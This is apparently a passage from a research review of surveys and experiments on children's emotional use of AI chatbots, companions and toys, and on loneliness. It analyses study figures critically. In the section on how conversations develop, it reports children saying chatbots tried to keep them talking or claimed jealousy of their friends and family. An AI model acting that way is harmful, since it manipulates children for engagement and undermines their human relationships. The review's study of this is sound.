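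Personal conversations with assistants often develop gradually. Among children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, 9% said they had done so from the first time they used it, 34% after using it a few times, and 35% after using it lots of times. These figures rely on children's memories, but they fit the idea that children start with schoolwork and move on to personal troubles better than the idea that they go looking for an artificial friend. Only 5% of users of either kind of chatbot said they had ever used one because they wanted a friend.

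Some children also reported the kind of chatbot behaviour that De Freitas expects to make users feel guilty. Among users of either product, 8% said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 3% said one had claimed to be jealous of time they spent with friends or family. The survey does not show whether the children felt guilty or stayed longer as a result.

### Emotional support and feeling understood

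The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked the narrower question of whether teenagers who used chatbots had ever used one to "get emotional support or advice". Twelve per cent of all the teenagers surveyed had, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. The results, reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), come from a survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025. The families came from a randomly recruited panel, and the margin of error was 3.3 percentage points.

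A newer US survey seems to show far more of this. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's Census, reports a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, which the polling firm SSRS conducted from 18 to 26 March 2026. It also used a randomly recruited panel, and its margin of error was 3.8 points. It defined AI very broadly, including chatbots, image generators, writing assistants and the summaries at the top of search results. Of the children surveyed, 86% used AI in some form, and 37% of those users, or 32% of all the children, had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems.

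The table shows the closest measures from the four surveys side by side. Every percentage is a share of all the children surveyed, including those who never use AI.

| Survey | Children | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Used a companion for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
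| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Chatted with a chatbot about feelings or challenges | 17% |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |

The higher figures further down the table don't establish a rising trend, because the surveys worded their questions differently. A boy who asks a chatbot how to tell his coach he wants to quit has discussed a personal problem, but he may not think of the answer as emotional support. The Census also asked how often children did each thing and counted any answer other than "never". Its figure falls from 32% to about 20% if children who discussed feelings less than once a month are excluded. That is still well above Pew's 12%, and the surveys can't show how much of the remaining difference is due to wording and how much to growth over the six months between them.

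The Census goes further than the others by asking whether children feel understood. Of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 25% agreed that they sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do. Three figures give the share of all children who have both confided in AI and felt this way:

0.86 (use AI) × 0.37 (of those, discuss feelings) × 0.25 (of those, feel better understood) ≈ 0.08

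That is about 8% of children aged 9 to 17, or roughly 95 of the 1,204 who took part. Sampling error alone could move the estimate by about two points either way. As a check, 11% of all AI users in the same survey agreed with the statement, which is a little over 9% of all children. The extra percentage point or two comes from children who agreed but had never discussed their feelings with AI.

This 8% is unrelated to the 8% of Australian children who had used a companion app, and it does not measure how many children are attached to AI. Another Census question comes closer. Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, and 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend, and 5% an AI chatbot. The question is hypothetical and covers only the safe haven, one of the four markers. But the answers suggest that few children would turn to a chatbot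 first for comfort, even though about a third have discussed feelings or problems with AI.

In the Census, 20% of users also said it would be very or somewhat hard to give up AI for a month. Some of these children may feel separation distress at losing a confidant, but others may only dread writing essays alone, and the question doesn't distinguish between them.

### Flirting and romance

The best figures for romance come from surveys that asked teenagers about themselves. Robb and Mann's 8% is one. In Australia, 7% of the teenagers who had used an assistant or companion had used one to flirt with, be romantic with or date, which is about 6% of all the teenagers surveyed. The two results are close even though the surveys defined companions very differently, perhaps because teenagers can tell whether they have flirted with a chatbot without knowing what kind of product it is. Both figures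 include anyone who flirted once as a joke, so the share who consider themselves in a relationship with a chatbot, which neither survey measured, must be smaller.

A much higher figure, 19%, comes from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that works on civil rights and technology. *Hand in Hand* surveyed 1,030 US students in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18) between June and August 2025. It asked whether the students "or a friend of theirs" had used AI in various ways during the past school year. 
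In response, 19% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, 42% that they or a friend had used it as a friend or companion, and 42% that they or a friend had used it for mental health support. The headline of Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) adds "or knows someone who has", but a reader could easily remember only the first half.

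Laird and colleagues' result is compatible with a rate well below one in five, because asking students about their friends as well as themselves can greatly inflate the figure. Suppose that 3.5% of students have had a romantic relationship with AI, and that each student knows about the habits of five friends. If the relationships were spread at random, the chance that at least one of the six people had had one would be 1 − 0.965⁶, or about 19%. The real rate could be higher or lower than 3.5%, because friends tend to be alike and may keep such relationships secret.

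### Which children use companions more

In an Australian survey, 12% of children with a disability had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of other children. The survey relied on parents' reports and defined disability broadly, including neurodivergence, such as autism, and diagnosed mental health conditions. Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion. About half of that group were also neurodivergent, so the results for the two groups overlap too much to treat as separate findings.

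The largest difference was by sexuality. Among sexually diverse teenagers, a category that includes those still working out their sexuality, 27% had used a companion, compared with 8% of straight teenagers. Only 96 sexually diverse teenagers took part, so the 27% represents about 26 people and could easily be several points off, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Herbert and colleagues suggest that these teenagers may be looking for a connection they can't find among people nearby, but the survey didn't test that.

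Neither group was more likely than its peers to have used an assistant, so the difference isn't just that some children use more AI of every kind. But both groups used chatbots for more personal purposes. Among users of either product, 39% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had asked for advice about their mental health, compared with 18% of children without a disability. Among teenagers who used chatbots, 21% of those who were sexually diverse had flirted with one or used one romantically, compared with 5% of those who were straight.

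Laird and colleagues found that half of students in US schools with a formal support plan for a disability had back-and-forth conversations with AI at least once a week, compared with 30% of other students. Those conversations could be about anything, including schoolwork that the disability makes harder.

In the Pew survey, 21% of Black teenagers had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. The margin of error for Black teenagers was nearly 8 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. McClain and colleagues do not explain the gap. Boys and girls used chatbots in much the same ways in both the Pew and Australian surveys.

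Children use chatbots differently at different ages. In the Census, the share of AI users who had discussed feelings or personal problems rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. In Australia, however, children aged 10 to 12 were more likely than teenagers to hang out with a chatbot or chat about their interests (21% against 15%). The age group in which these bonds appear most common therefore depends on whether a survey counts emotional disclosure or friendly chat.

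All these surveys probably miss some of the children who matter most. In the Pew survey, 449 of the 2,067 eligible parents, more than one in five, did not allow the researchers to contact their teenager. Children whose parents are wary of AI, or who are in conflict with their parents, may be less likely to appear in the results.

### Why the link with loneliness has no direction

Lonely children are more likely to use AI for personal matters. In the Census, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Children who found it hard to make friends were also more likely to feel that AI understood them better than most people do (22%, against 8% of those who had no trouble making friends). Among children who were often lonely, 14% would choose an AI chatbot first for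 talking about their feelings, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

Loneliness was also more common among children who used AI more often. Of those who used it daily, 54% were lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This is weaker evidence about companionship because daily use includes homework and search summaries.

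The Census is cross-sectional (it questioned each child only once), so it can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. For example, two 15-year-olds who filled it in in March could both report being lonely and using AI every day, but for different reasons. One might have moved to a new school in January, known nobody there, and started talking to a chatbot in the evenings (compensation). The other might have started talking to a chatbot in January, enjoyed it, and gradually stopped going to the lunch club where she saw her friends (displacement).

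A third girl could give the same answers because she is depressed. Depression might make her withdraw from her friends and keep her awake at night, leading to both the loneliness and the late conversations without either causing the other. Common Sense Media acknowledges all three possibilities. The Australian findings on mental health have the same problem, since a diagnosis might lead a child to use a companion, using a companion might worsen a condition, or a difficult home might contribute to both.

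Statistical adjustment can account only for the causes that researchers measured. Asking the girls when each change began would help a little more, but a lonely teenager may not remember whether she stopped going to lunch club before or after the chatbot became a habit.

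## Experiments and observed play with children

The Census couldn't show whether loneliness or AI use came first, because the children had decided how much AI to use. In an experiment, the researchers decide what each child sees. If they show every child both a warm chatbot and a plainer one, in random order, loneliness alone can't explain why the warm one gets higher ratings. Researchers can give a 13-year-old two conversations to read, or a 4-year-old an AI toy for a play session, but they can't easily arrange a year-long friendship with an AI, so most of these experiments test first impressions.

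### A warm chatbot compared with a frank one

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, compared two styles of chatbot. The relational style uses warmth, first-person feeling and promises such as "I'm always here". The transparent style is kind, but the chatbot says that it is an AI without feelings. The workshop groups that Neugnot-Cerioli describes wrote replies that differed in much the same way, but didn't test them on teenagers. Kim, Xie and Yang showed 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations in random order, one in each style. In both, a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and finally decides to raise it with them the next day.

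The relational chatbot says it hates what happened, it cares, and it is proud of the student. The transparent chatbot says AI doesn't experience feelings, mentions that many students feel the same way, and refers to research on teamwork. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them close in length, at 175 and 179 words.

After each conversation, the adolescents rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings. P is the probability of a gap between styles at least as large as the one observed if style made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

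| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | < 0.001 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 | < 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.082 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.015 |

Style made the most difference to closeness. But the researchers measured closeness with a single item, which ran from "not emotionally close" to "emotionally close", and the adolescents had only read the chats. A girl who gave the relational chatbot a 4 may have meant that she felt close to it or that it seemed close to the student in the story, or she may just have been describing how it talked.

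Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful is doubtful. The gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the styles were equally helpful, and the gap is larger than the one in trust, which the researchers accept as real. The study therefore doesn't show that a company could remove the promises of friendship without losing anything that children find useful.

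The result probably depends on how they adjusted for the adolescents' background, such as age and gender. The two helpfulness ratings had standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 1.04 and 1.14. Without the adjustment, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far it might be off by chance, could not be more than

(1.04 + 1.14) / √284 ≈ 0.13

The gap of 0.41 is over three times its standard error, and about twice is normally enough for statistical significance. A simple comparison of the same ratings would therefore have favoured the relational chatbot. The adolescents probably did find it somewhat more helpful.

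The admission of being an AI may not be what made the transparent chatbot less helpful. The chatbot also sounded stiff, referring to itself in the third person and never asking if the student wanted to talk. The student's lines differ between the two conversations as well. In the relational one, the day was "awful" and the group "totally ignored" the student's ideas, while in the transparent one the day "wasn't good". Some readers may have been responding to how unhappy the student sounded.

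Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the individual cues from the tone. None of the adolescents read a reply like this invented one: "I'm an AI, so I can't know how that felt, but being ignored by your own group is rotten. Shall we work out what you could say?" If they had rated it as helpful as the relational chatbot but lower for closeness, that would be much better evidence that a chatbot can be honest about being an AI without being less helpful.

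### Who preferred the warm chatbot

The researchers also asked which chatbot people would choose. Among adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational one, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents were more wary of the relational chatbot, which promises always to be there, but more of them still preferred it (53.4%) than preferred the transparent one (28.8%).

These percentages leave out 27 adolescents who didn't want to chat with either chatbot and four who weren't sure. The 66.8% is 169 of the remaining 253 adolescents. Those 169 are about 60% of all 284. Almost as many adolescents wanted neither chatbot (27) as preferred the transparent one (35). The parents' figure also falls, to just under half, when the 19 parents who wanted neither or were unsure are included.

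Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to report more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents tended to rate family relationships as poorer. On all three scales, 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation.

| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
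| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

The paper's title describes the adolescents who were drawn to the relational style as "socially and emotionally vulnerable", which seems too strong for most of them. Their average anxiety was close to normal, while the small group who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm. The relational group's family relationships were only about a third of a standard deviation below average. Preference accounted for around 5% of the variation in family relationships, so many adolescents with happy families must also have chosen the relational chatbot.

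The findings on friends and mood are weaker still. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer friendships than those who liked both equally, but not significantly poorer than those who preferred the transparent one. Parents' ratings of depression didn't differ significantly between the groups, and no two groups differed significantly in social isolation.

The study's random order helps isolate the effect of style, but not the effect of family, because nobody assigned the adolescents to happy or unhappy families. As with loneliness in the Census, the direction of the link is unclear, and Kim and colleagues accept that a third cause, such as parenting style, could also explain it.

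The families may also be unusual. They came from an online research platform, and 58% of the adolescents had used an AI companion app, as had 52% of their parents. Teenagers who have never tried one might react differently to a chatbot that says it cares.

### Asking a parent or asking ChatGPT

Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden had younger children talk to a chatbot themselves. Their study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. For each of 21 questions, the child had to choose who would answer, either a parent in a nearby room, reached by smartphone, or ChatGPT's voice on an iPad.

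Seven questions were about facts, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word as a baby. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. The researchers muted the microphones between turns so that parents wouldn't know when their child had passed them over.

They scored each kind of question from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). The table converts the average scores into the number of questions, out of seven, that children asked ChatGPT.

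| Questions about | Age 6 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The researchers had expected children to choose ChatGPT for questions about facts and parents for questions about the child's own life. They made no prediction for questions about other people. On those questions, the children chose ChatGPT at least as often as they did on facts, so they didn't seem to think a parent would better understand something like a puzzling stare.

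Most of the children (82%) said ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. Yet 51% said it knew more than their parents, while 23% said their parents knew more and 26% said both knew the same. Only one of the eight-year-olds thought a parent knew more. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

The set-up probably favoured ChatGPT. Before the questions began, the children had chatted with it for about five minutes and seen a demonstration of its abilities. The researchers had also told it the children's names and interests. ChatGPT was a novelty, whereas the children could ask their mother questions any day. SmarterArticles also reports that the researchers used only one AI system, recruited from one fairly homogeneous university city, and didn't ask the children to explain their choices.

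### Why choosing whom to ask is different from attachment

A child can prefer ChatGPT's answers without being attached to it, or any less attached to her parents. The questions in the Uppsala study weren't upsetting, so the children's choices couldn't show whom they would go to for comfort. A six-year-old might ask ChatGPT what a silent stare means. If a classmate stares at her all through lunch the next week and she comes home in tears, she may well go to her father, even if she expects ChatGPT to have a better explanation.

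Her father's presence may even have made it easier for her to choose the iPad. The six-year-old tried out a talking machine while her father waited in a nearby room, and she could have been using him as a secure base, like the toddler at the playground. The study can't show whether she was, because it had no comparison group of children whose parents were out of reach.

Children also change informants to suit the question, rather than staying loyal to one. *The Minds That Matter*, a study of how children judge robots, offered them a "Mind" robot and a "Heart" robot. The odds of choosing the Mind robot were about 2.5 times as high in a factual condition as in a social one, and this difference grew with age. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* similarly found, in 80 children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8, that trust in a voice assistant for facts and in a human for personal information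 increased with age. The Uppsala children's choices about facts and their own lives fit this pattern, but their willingness to ask a machine about other people is more surprising.

Children can also prefer to ask a machine without trusting it more than a person. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged 5 and 6 choose whether to ask an Amazon Echo or a human about obscure animals. The children preferred to ask the Echo, but when the Echo and the human contradicted each other, the children didn't favour either answer.

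When answers conflict, children may believe a person they know. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes a study in which Chinese children aged 5 to 8 heard conflicting answers from the internet and their teacher about how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. Most believed the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. They also believed other children over the internet. The Uppsala children chose whom to ask but never had to choose between conflicting answers from a parent and ChatGPT, so they might have favored their parents more if they had.

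The Uppsala study raises a concern about learning instead. Astor and colleagues suggest that often asking AI to explain what others think and feel may shape the concepts children use to understand people. A father who hears about the stare might know that the two girls fell out on Tuesday, or admit that he doesn't know the reason. ChatGPT can offer only general explanations unless the child mentions the falling-out. Over years, this could affect even a child who isn't attached to ChatGPT.

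### Young children and AI toys

Younger children often encounter AI in toys. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) notes that older talking toys, such as Mattel's Hello Barbie, used AI limited to specific tasks, while toys built on generative AI can hold open-ended conversations.

Children seem to want AI toys to be sociable. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), 71 young children each chose a familiar toy and designed an AI version of it. Most imagined something that would engage with people and support them. Sixteen wanted a partner for play, entertainment or adventure, such as racing or making people laugh. Nine started from an object such as a tennis ball, a guitar or a toy dumpling. The activity encouraged sociable designs because it had children describe their toy's personality, which is hard to do for an object without imagining it as a character. The study shows what children can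 imagine and would like, but not how they would feel about an AI toy they owned.

The closest observation of real play comes from AI in the Early Years, a University of Cambridge project led by Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre. It used Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio. According to UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation*, the toy contains an OpenAI chatbot, and the children were aged three to five. Christ's College, Cambridge says the researchers also ran an online survey and held focus groups with early-years educators.

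Some children showed affection. The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) describes a five-year-old, Charlotte, who chatted to Gabbo about her family and a heart she had drawn, offered it a couple of kisses, and then told it that she loved it. The toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," according to CHIA's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards*. In another exchange, a three-year-old said "I'm sad", and Gabbo told the child not to worry and said that it was happy.

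Gabbo handled both moments badly, and the second is more relevant to attachment. A child who says she is sad gives the listener a chance to comfort her, as a safe haven would. Gabbo talked about itself instead. A child who always got that kind of answer would have little reason to go back for comfort, though a better chatbot might have responded well.

Charlotte's declaration is hard to interpret. Five-year-olds kiss teddy bears and say they love them, and an attachment takes longer to form than one conversation at a play centre allows. She may have been playing, or being polite to something that had complimented her drawing.

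The toy also couldn't recognise interruptions or tell a child's voice from an adult's, according to UNB, and Dezeen (2026) reports that it repeatedly blocked social and pretend play. An ordinary teddy bear doesn't block pretend play, because the child decides what role it has. Still, some early-years practitioners told the researchers that such toys might eventually help with language and communication, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The project lasted a year, but this doesn't mean that it followed children who had lived with Gabbo for a year.

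### Feelings, secrets and separation

Many children believe that a talking device has feelings, and this belief doesn't necessarily fade as they get older. Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings* describes a University of Edinburgh study in which Valentina Andries and colleagues asked children if Alexa would feel left out of a conversation that didn't include it. 38% of 8-year-olds said yes, compared with 72% of 10-year-olds and 73% of 11-year-olds. One possible reason is that older children know more about being left out and can more easily imagine Alexa feeling that way. A child who believes this may feel guilty about ignoring a chatbot, the kind of reaction De Freitas's theory of caregiving predicts, but the question about Alexa didn't test for guilt.

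Some older children describe the bond in stronger terms. The University of Oulu in Finland ran a workshop with 10- to 12-year-olds, many of whom called AI a friend and said they felt attached to it. Before the workshop, only one parent thought their child had any experience with AI. The children's answers are a good reason to ask more questions, but they don't show whether these bonds are attachments, because children use "attached" as loosely as adults do.

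The best evidence about whether children would tell a machine secrets comes from research on robots, an older technology than AI companions. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a human naming objects. GOOD's *Kids are more inclined to trust machines than humans, suggests study* reports that the children preferred a reliable robot to a reliable human and would also rather tell the robot a secret. But they never had to tell either of them anything, and the human was a stranger on a screen, so the children might still confide in a relative first.

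Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design tested children aged 3 to 5 with a human and a robot that had both got things wrong. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that the younger children were more likely to accept new information from the human than from the robot.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier robot experiments that resemble the comparison between relational and transparent chatbots. In these, van Straten, Peter and Kühne made it explicit to children that a robot lacked human psychological capacities. According to Kim and colleagues, the children anthropomorphised the robot less, but also felt less close to it and trusted it less. This fits the adolescents' ratings and makes it less likely that those ratings were due only to the wording of two conversations. Festerling and Siraj were less sure that pointing out a robot's limits changes how children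 see it, so the effect may depend on how this is done.

There is much less evidence about separation. In Shah and Murphy-Reuter's account, the 5-year-old may have looked for a charger because he missed Gremmy or because he was following its instructions. A fairer test would be to see how a child reacts when a toy's battery runs out without the toy asking for help.

### From a first impression to a friendship

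A short experiment works well for testing a single design cue. Kim and colleagues suggest varying narrower features, such as first-person pronouns, memory or particular promises. Researchers could write two versions of a conversation, one in which the chatbot says "I'm always here" and one without that sentence, and randomly assign half the children to see each. If the first group felt closer to the chatbot, the sentence would be the most likely reason. That result would be useful even if each child took part for only ten minutes.

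The same ten-minute session couldn't show how the sentence affects a child who hears it every night. She might stop noticing it after a week, or come to depend on it during a bad term, and either could follow from the same first rating. The effect on her friendships is even harder to measure. When a child in the Uppsala study chose the iPad, she gave up nothing, because her parent was waiting in a nearby room and went home with her afterwards. An hour with a chatbot can displace time with a friend only if the child could have spent that hour with the friend, and a laboratory session removes that choice.

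Claims about the development of very young children depend heavily on research with older ones. Çeri and Yılmaz review early childhood but acknowledge that the studies behind their claims about social effects include one of preteens at an outdoor camp, another of primary-school children, and autism research covering a wide range of ages. Policy work has mostly neglected AI's effects on children's relationships and attachment. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, and that only 5.26% of them explored these effects, which would fit two documents out of 38.

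## Studies that follow users over weeks and months

Researchers who question the same children twice can see whether loneliness or heavy chatbot use came first. A survey in late January would have shown the difference between the two lonely 15-year-olds who gave the Census the same answers in March. The girl who was new at her school would have been lonely but hardly using the chatbot yet, while the other girl would have been chatting with it every evening and still going to her lunch club.

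### Compensation, displacement and stimulation

The new girl is compensating: she turned to a chatbot because she already lacked human contact. For the girl who left her lunch club, the chatbot displaced human contact she would otherwise have had. Under a more hopeful hypothesis, stimulation, practice with a chatbot leads to more human contact. For example, a shy boy might rehearse asking to join a game and then ask. The three hypotheses predict different sequences of changes in chatbot use and human contact.

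| Hypothesis | In the earlier survey | In the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Little or poor human contact | More chatbot use |
| Displacement | More chatbot use | Less human contact |
| Stimulation | More chatbot use | More human contact |

Compensation is compatible with either displacement or stimulation, because it explains why a child starts using a chatbot, while the other two describe what happens afterwards. The new girl might use the chatbot to get through a bad month and then make friends, or she might get comfortable with it and stop trying to make any. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, suggest that compensation and displacement may reinforce each other, but most of the studies they reviewed questioned people only once.

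### Why friction with friends may be worth having

Displacement would matter most if children learn something from each other that a chatbot can't teach them. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that they learn from social friction, meaning the disagreement, rejection, negotiation and repair in human relationships. Suppose a 14-year-old boy jokes about a friend's haircut and expects a laugh, but the friend goes quiet and sits somewhere else the next day. Psychologists call this mismatch a prediction error. It gives the boy a reason to revise what he believed about the joke, apologize and see whether that helps. If he tells the same joke to a chatbot that tends to agree with him, he gets the laugh he expected and doesn't learn how his friend would react.

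Neugnot-Cerioli adds that how people learn from feedback, including how much weight they give it, is still changing during adolescence. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the psychologist Thao Ha similarly describes teenagers' moments of social connection as "little building blocks" for later relationships. Ha also contributed to Neugnot-Cerioli's report, so their views are not independent.

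The research behind this argument is about how adolescents learn from feedback and peers. Applying it to chatbots also requires assuming that time with a chatbot replaces time with peers. A boy who argues with his friends all day at school and talks to a chatbot late at night may miss very little conflict with peers.

The argument can also count in a chatbot's favour. An anxious girl who expects her classmates to laugh at her may avoid them and never learn that they wouldn't have laughed. Like the boy, she needs to find out that her prediction is wrong, which she can only do by spending time with them. If rehearsing with a chatbot gets her to do that, it increases the friction in her life. Neugnot-Cerioli accepts that rehearsal may help teenagers who are socially anxious or isolated, and reports that experts had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose than in ones that drift into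 companionship. The benefit depends largely on whether the girl goes on to have the real conversation or finds the rehearsal pleasant enough that she puts it off.

### The one panel of children

Only one study relevant to these hypotheses appears to have followed minors. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, averaging 13 years old, in spring 2022 and again that autumn. It measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI. The dependence measure used five statements adapted from smartphone addiction scales, including one about having tried and failed to cut down.

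The researchers then used a cross-lagged panel model to test whether depression and anxiety in spring predicted dependence on AI in autumn, and the reverse. Among children who were equally dependent in spring, those who were one standard deviation more depressed were, on average, 0.104 standard deviations more dependent in autumn. For anxiety, the figure was 0.078. Dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in autumn after accounting for their spring levels (0.018 for both).

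The sample was large enough to put a rough upper limit on any effect of dependence. The p-value for depression implies a margin of error of about 0.027, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.045. Dependence could therefore have a small effect on later depression, though probably not one as large as the link from depression to later dependence.

Children who used AI to escape from problems or to avoid being alone tended to become more dependent on it, while those who used it for fun or information did not. These motives accounted for only a small part of the link with distress.

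Huang and colleagues report that the share of dependent adolescents rose from 17% to 24%, but their threshold for dependence was low. An adolescent who disagreed with four of the questionnaire's statements and agreed with one would have counted as dependent.

The panel supports a version of compensation in which distress comes first, rather than a lack of company. It doesn't test displacement or stimulation, because the researchers didn't measure human contact. It provides little evidence about today's chatbots. The questionnaire's definition of AI covered voice assistants and service robots. The paper also lists ChatGPT and its Chinese rival ERNIE Bot as examples, but neither was publicly available in spring 2022. Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present. That may have been fair for children talking to Siri, but an AI companion that remembers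 secrets and sends the first message of the day is a very different product.

In September 2026, Nagata and colleagues still called the longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited". No published study appears to have followed under-18s who use AI companions and measured how much time they spend with other people.

The studies with participants closest in age to children are of college students, and their findings on social anxiety conflict. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes research on severely lonely students in China. Over five months, those who talked to Replika became less lonely than those who received standard psychological support. They also became less socially anxious and more confident in social situations, as stimulation would predict, although more confidence does not necessarily mean more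 contact with people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports three surveys of a different group of Chinese students. Students who felt more supported by AI were later slightly less lonely than their initial loneliness would predict, but they were also more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

### A year among adult Character.AI users

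The most direct evidence for displacement comes from adults. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in the United States and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Participants were 18 to 90 years old at the start, with a median age of 27. All had used the app for more than a month, so the study leaves out people who tried it and quickly lost interest.

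The researchers measured how intensely people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed. People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to still do so a year later (0.43, again in standard deviations). They also tended to use chatbots more for companionship later, even after accounting for how much they did so at the start. This fits the Australian children's recollection that personal conversations with ChatGPT developed gradually.

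At the follow-up, more intense users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (a link of 0.14 to 0.15, after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier). Multiplying the two links gives the size of the path from chatbot use through human contact to well-being:

−0.17 × 0.145 ≈ −0.025

A person who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely had well-being about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower by this route, a very small difference for any one person.

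By Zhang and colleagues' own estimates, reduced human contact explains only about 30% of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, which doesn't support their conclusion that it is the main explanation. They discounted the remaining link (−0.06) because it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but −0.06 is still their best estimate of its size.

A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up, with one question about the past week. A 26-year-old whose housemates moved out in the spring might see fewer people, talk to his chatbot more and feel worse. He would be using the chatbot to compensate for lost company, but his answers would also fit the displacement path. Chatbot use at the start, the only measure that clearly came first, did not directly predict lower well-being a year later once the researchers had accounted for later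 use.

The follow-up rate of 37% adds further doubt. Nearly all of the 743 people who didn't return had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them, so few had refused to answer questions about chatbots. But those who returned had used chatbots less intensely at the start than those who didn't, and had lower well-being. The people most likely to be missing were therefore heavy users with higher well-being, and losing them could make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical model of who returned, but the model can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

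A second year-long study found signs of both compensation and harm. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed 2,149 adults in four Western countries, of whom 979 completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution. The broader measure is more stable, so their evidence for compensation is somewhat stronger than their evidence for harm.

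### Relief from loneliness, tested by random assignment

In their experiments on momentary loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues avoided the problem of people choosing their own chatbot use. Participants who used a companion daily for a week got similar relief each time, but the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. A companion seems to ease loneliness temporarily without reducing it in the longer term.

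Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, looked for a more lasting benefit. For two weeks, participants texted a chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly selected first-year university student, or wrote a brief daily journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to be consistently supportive, using principles from relationship science, but texting it didn't provide the same psychological benefits as texting the student. De Freitas's caveats about this study apply, but having met someone and remembering earlier chats are also ordinary advantages of knowing a person.

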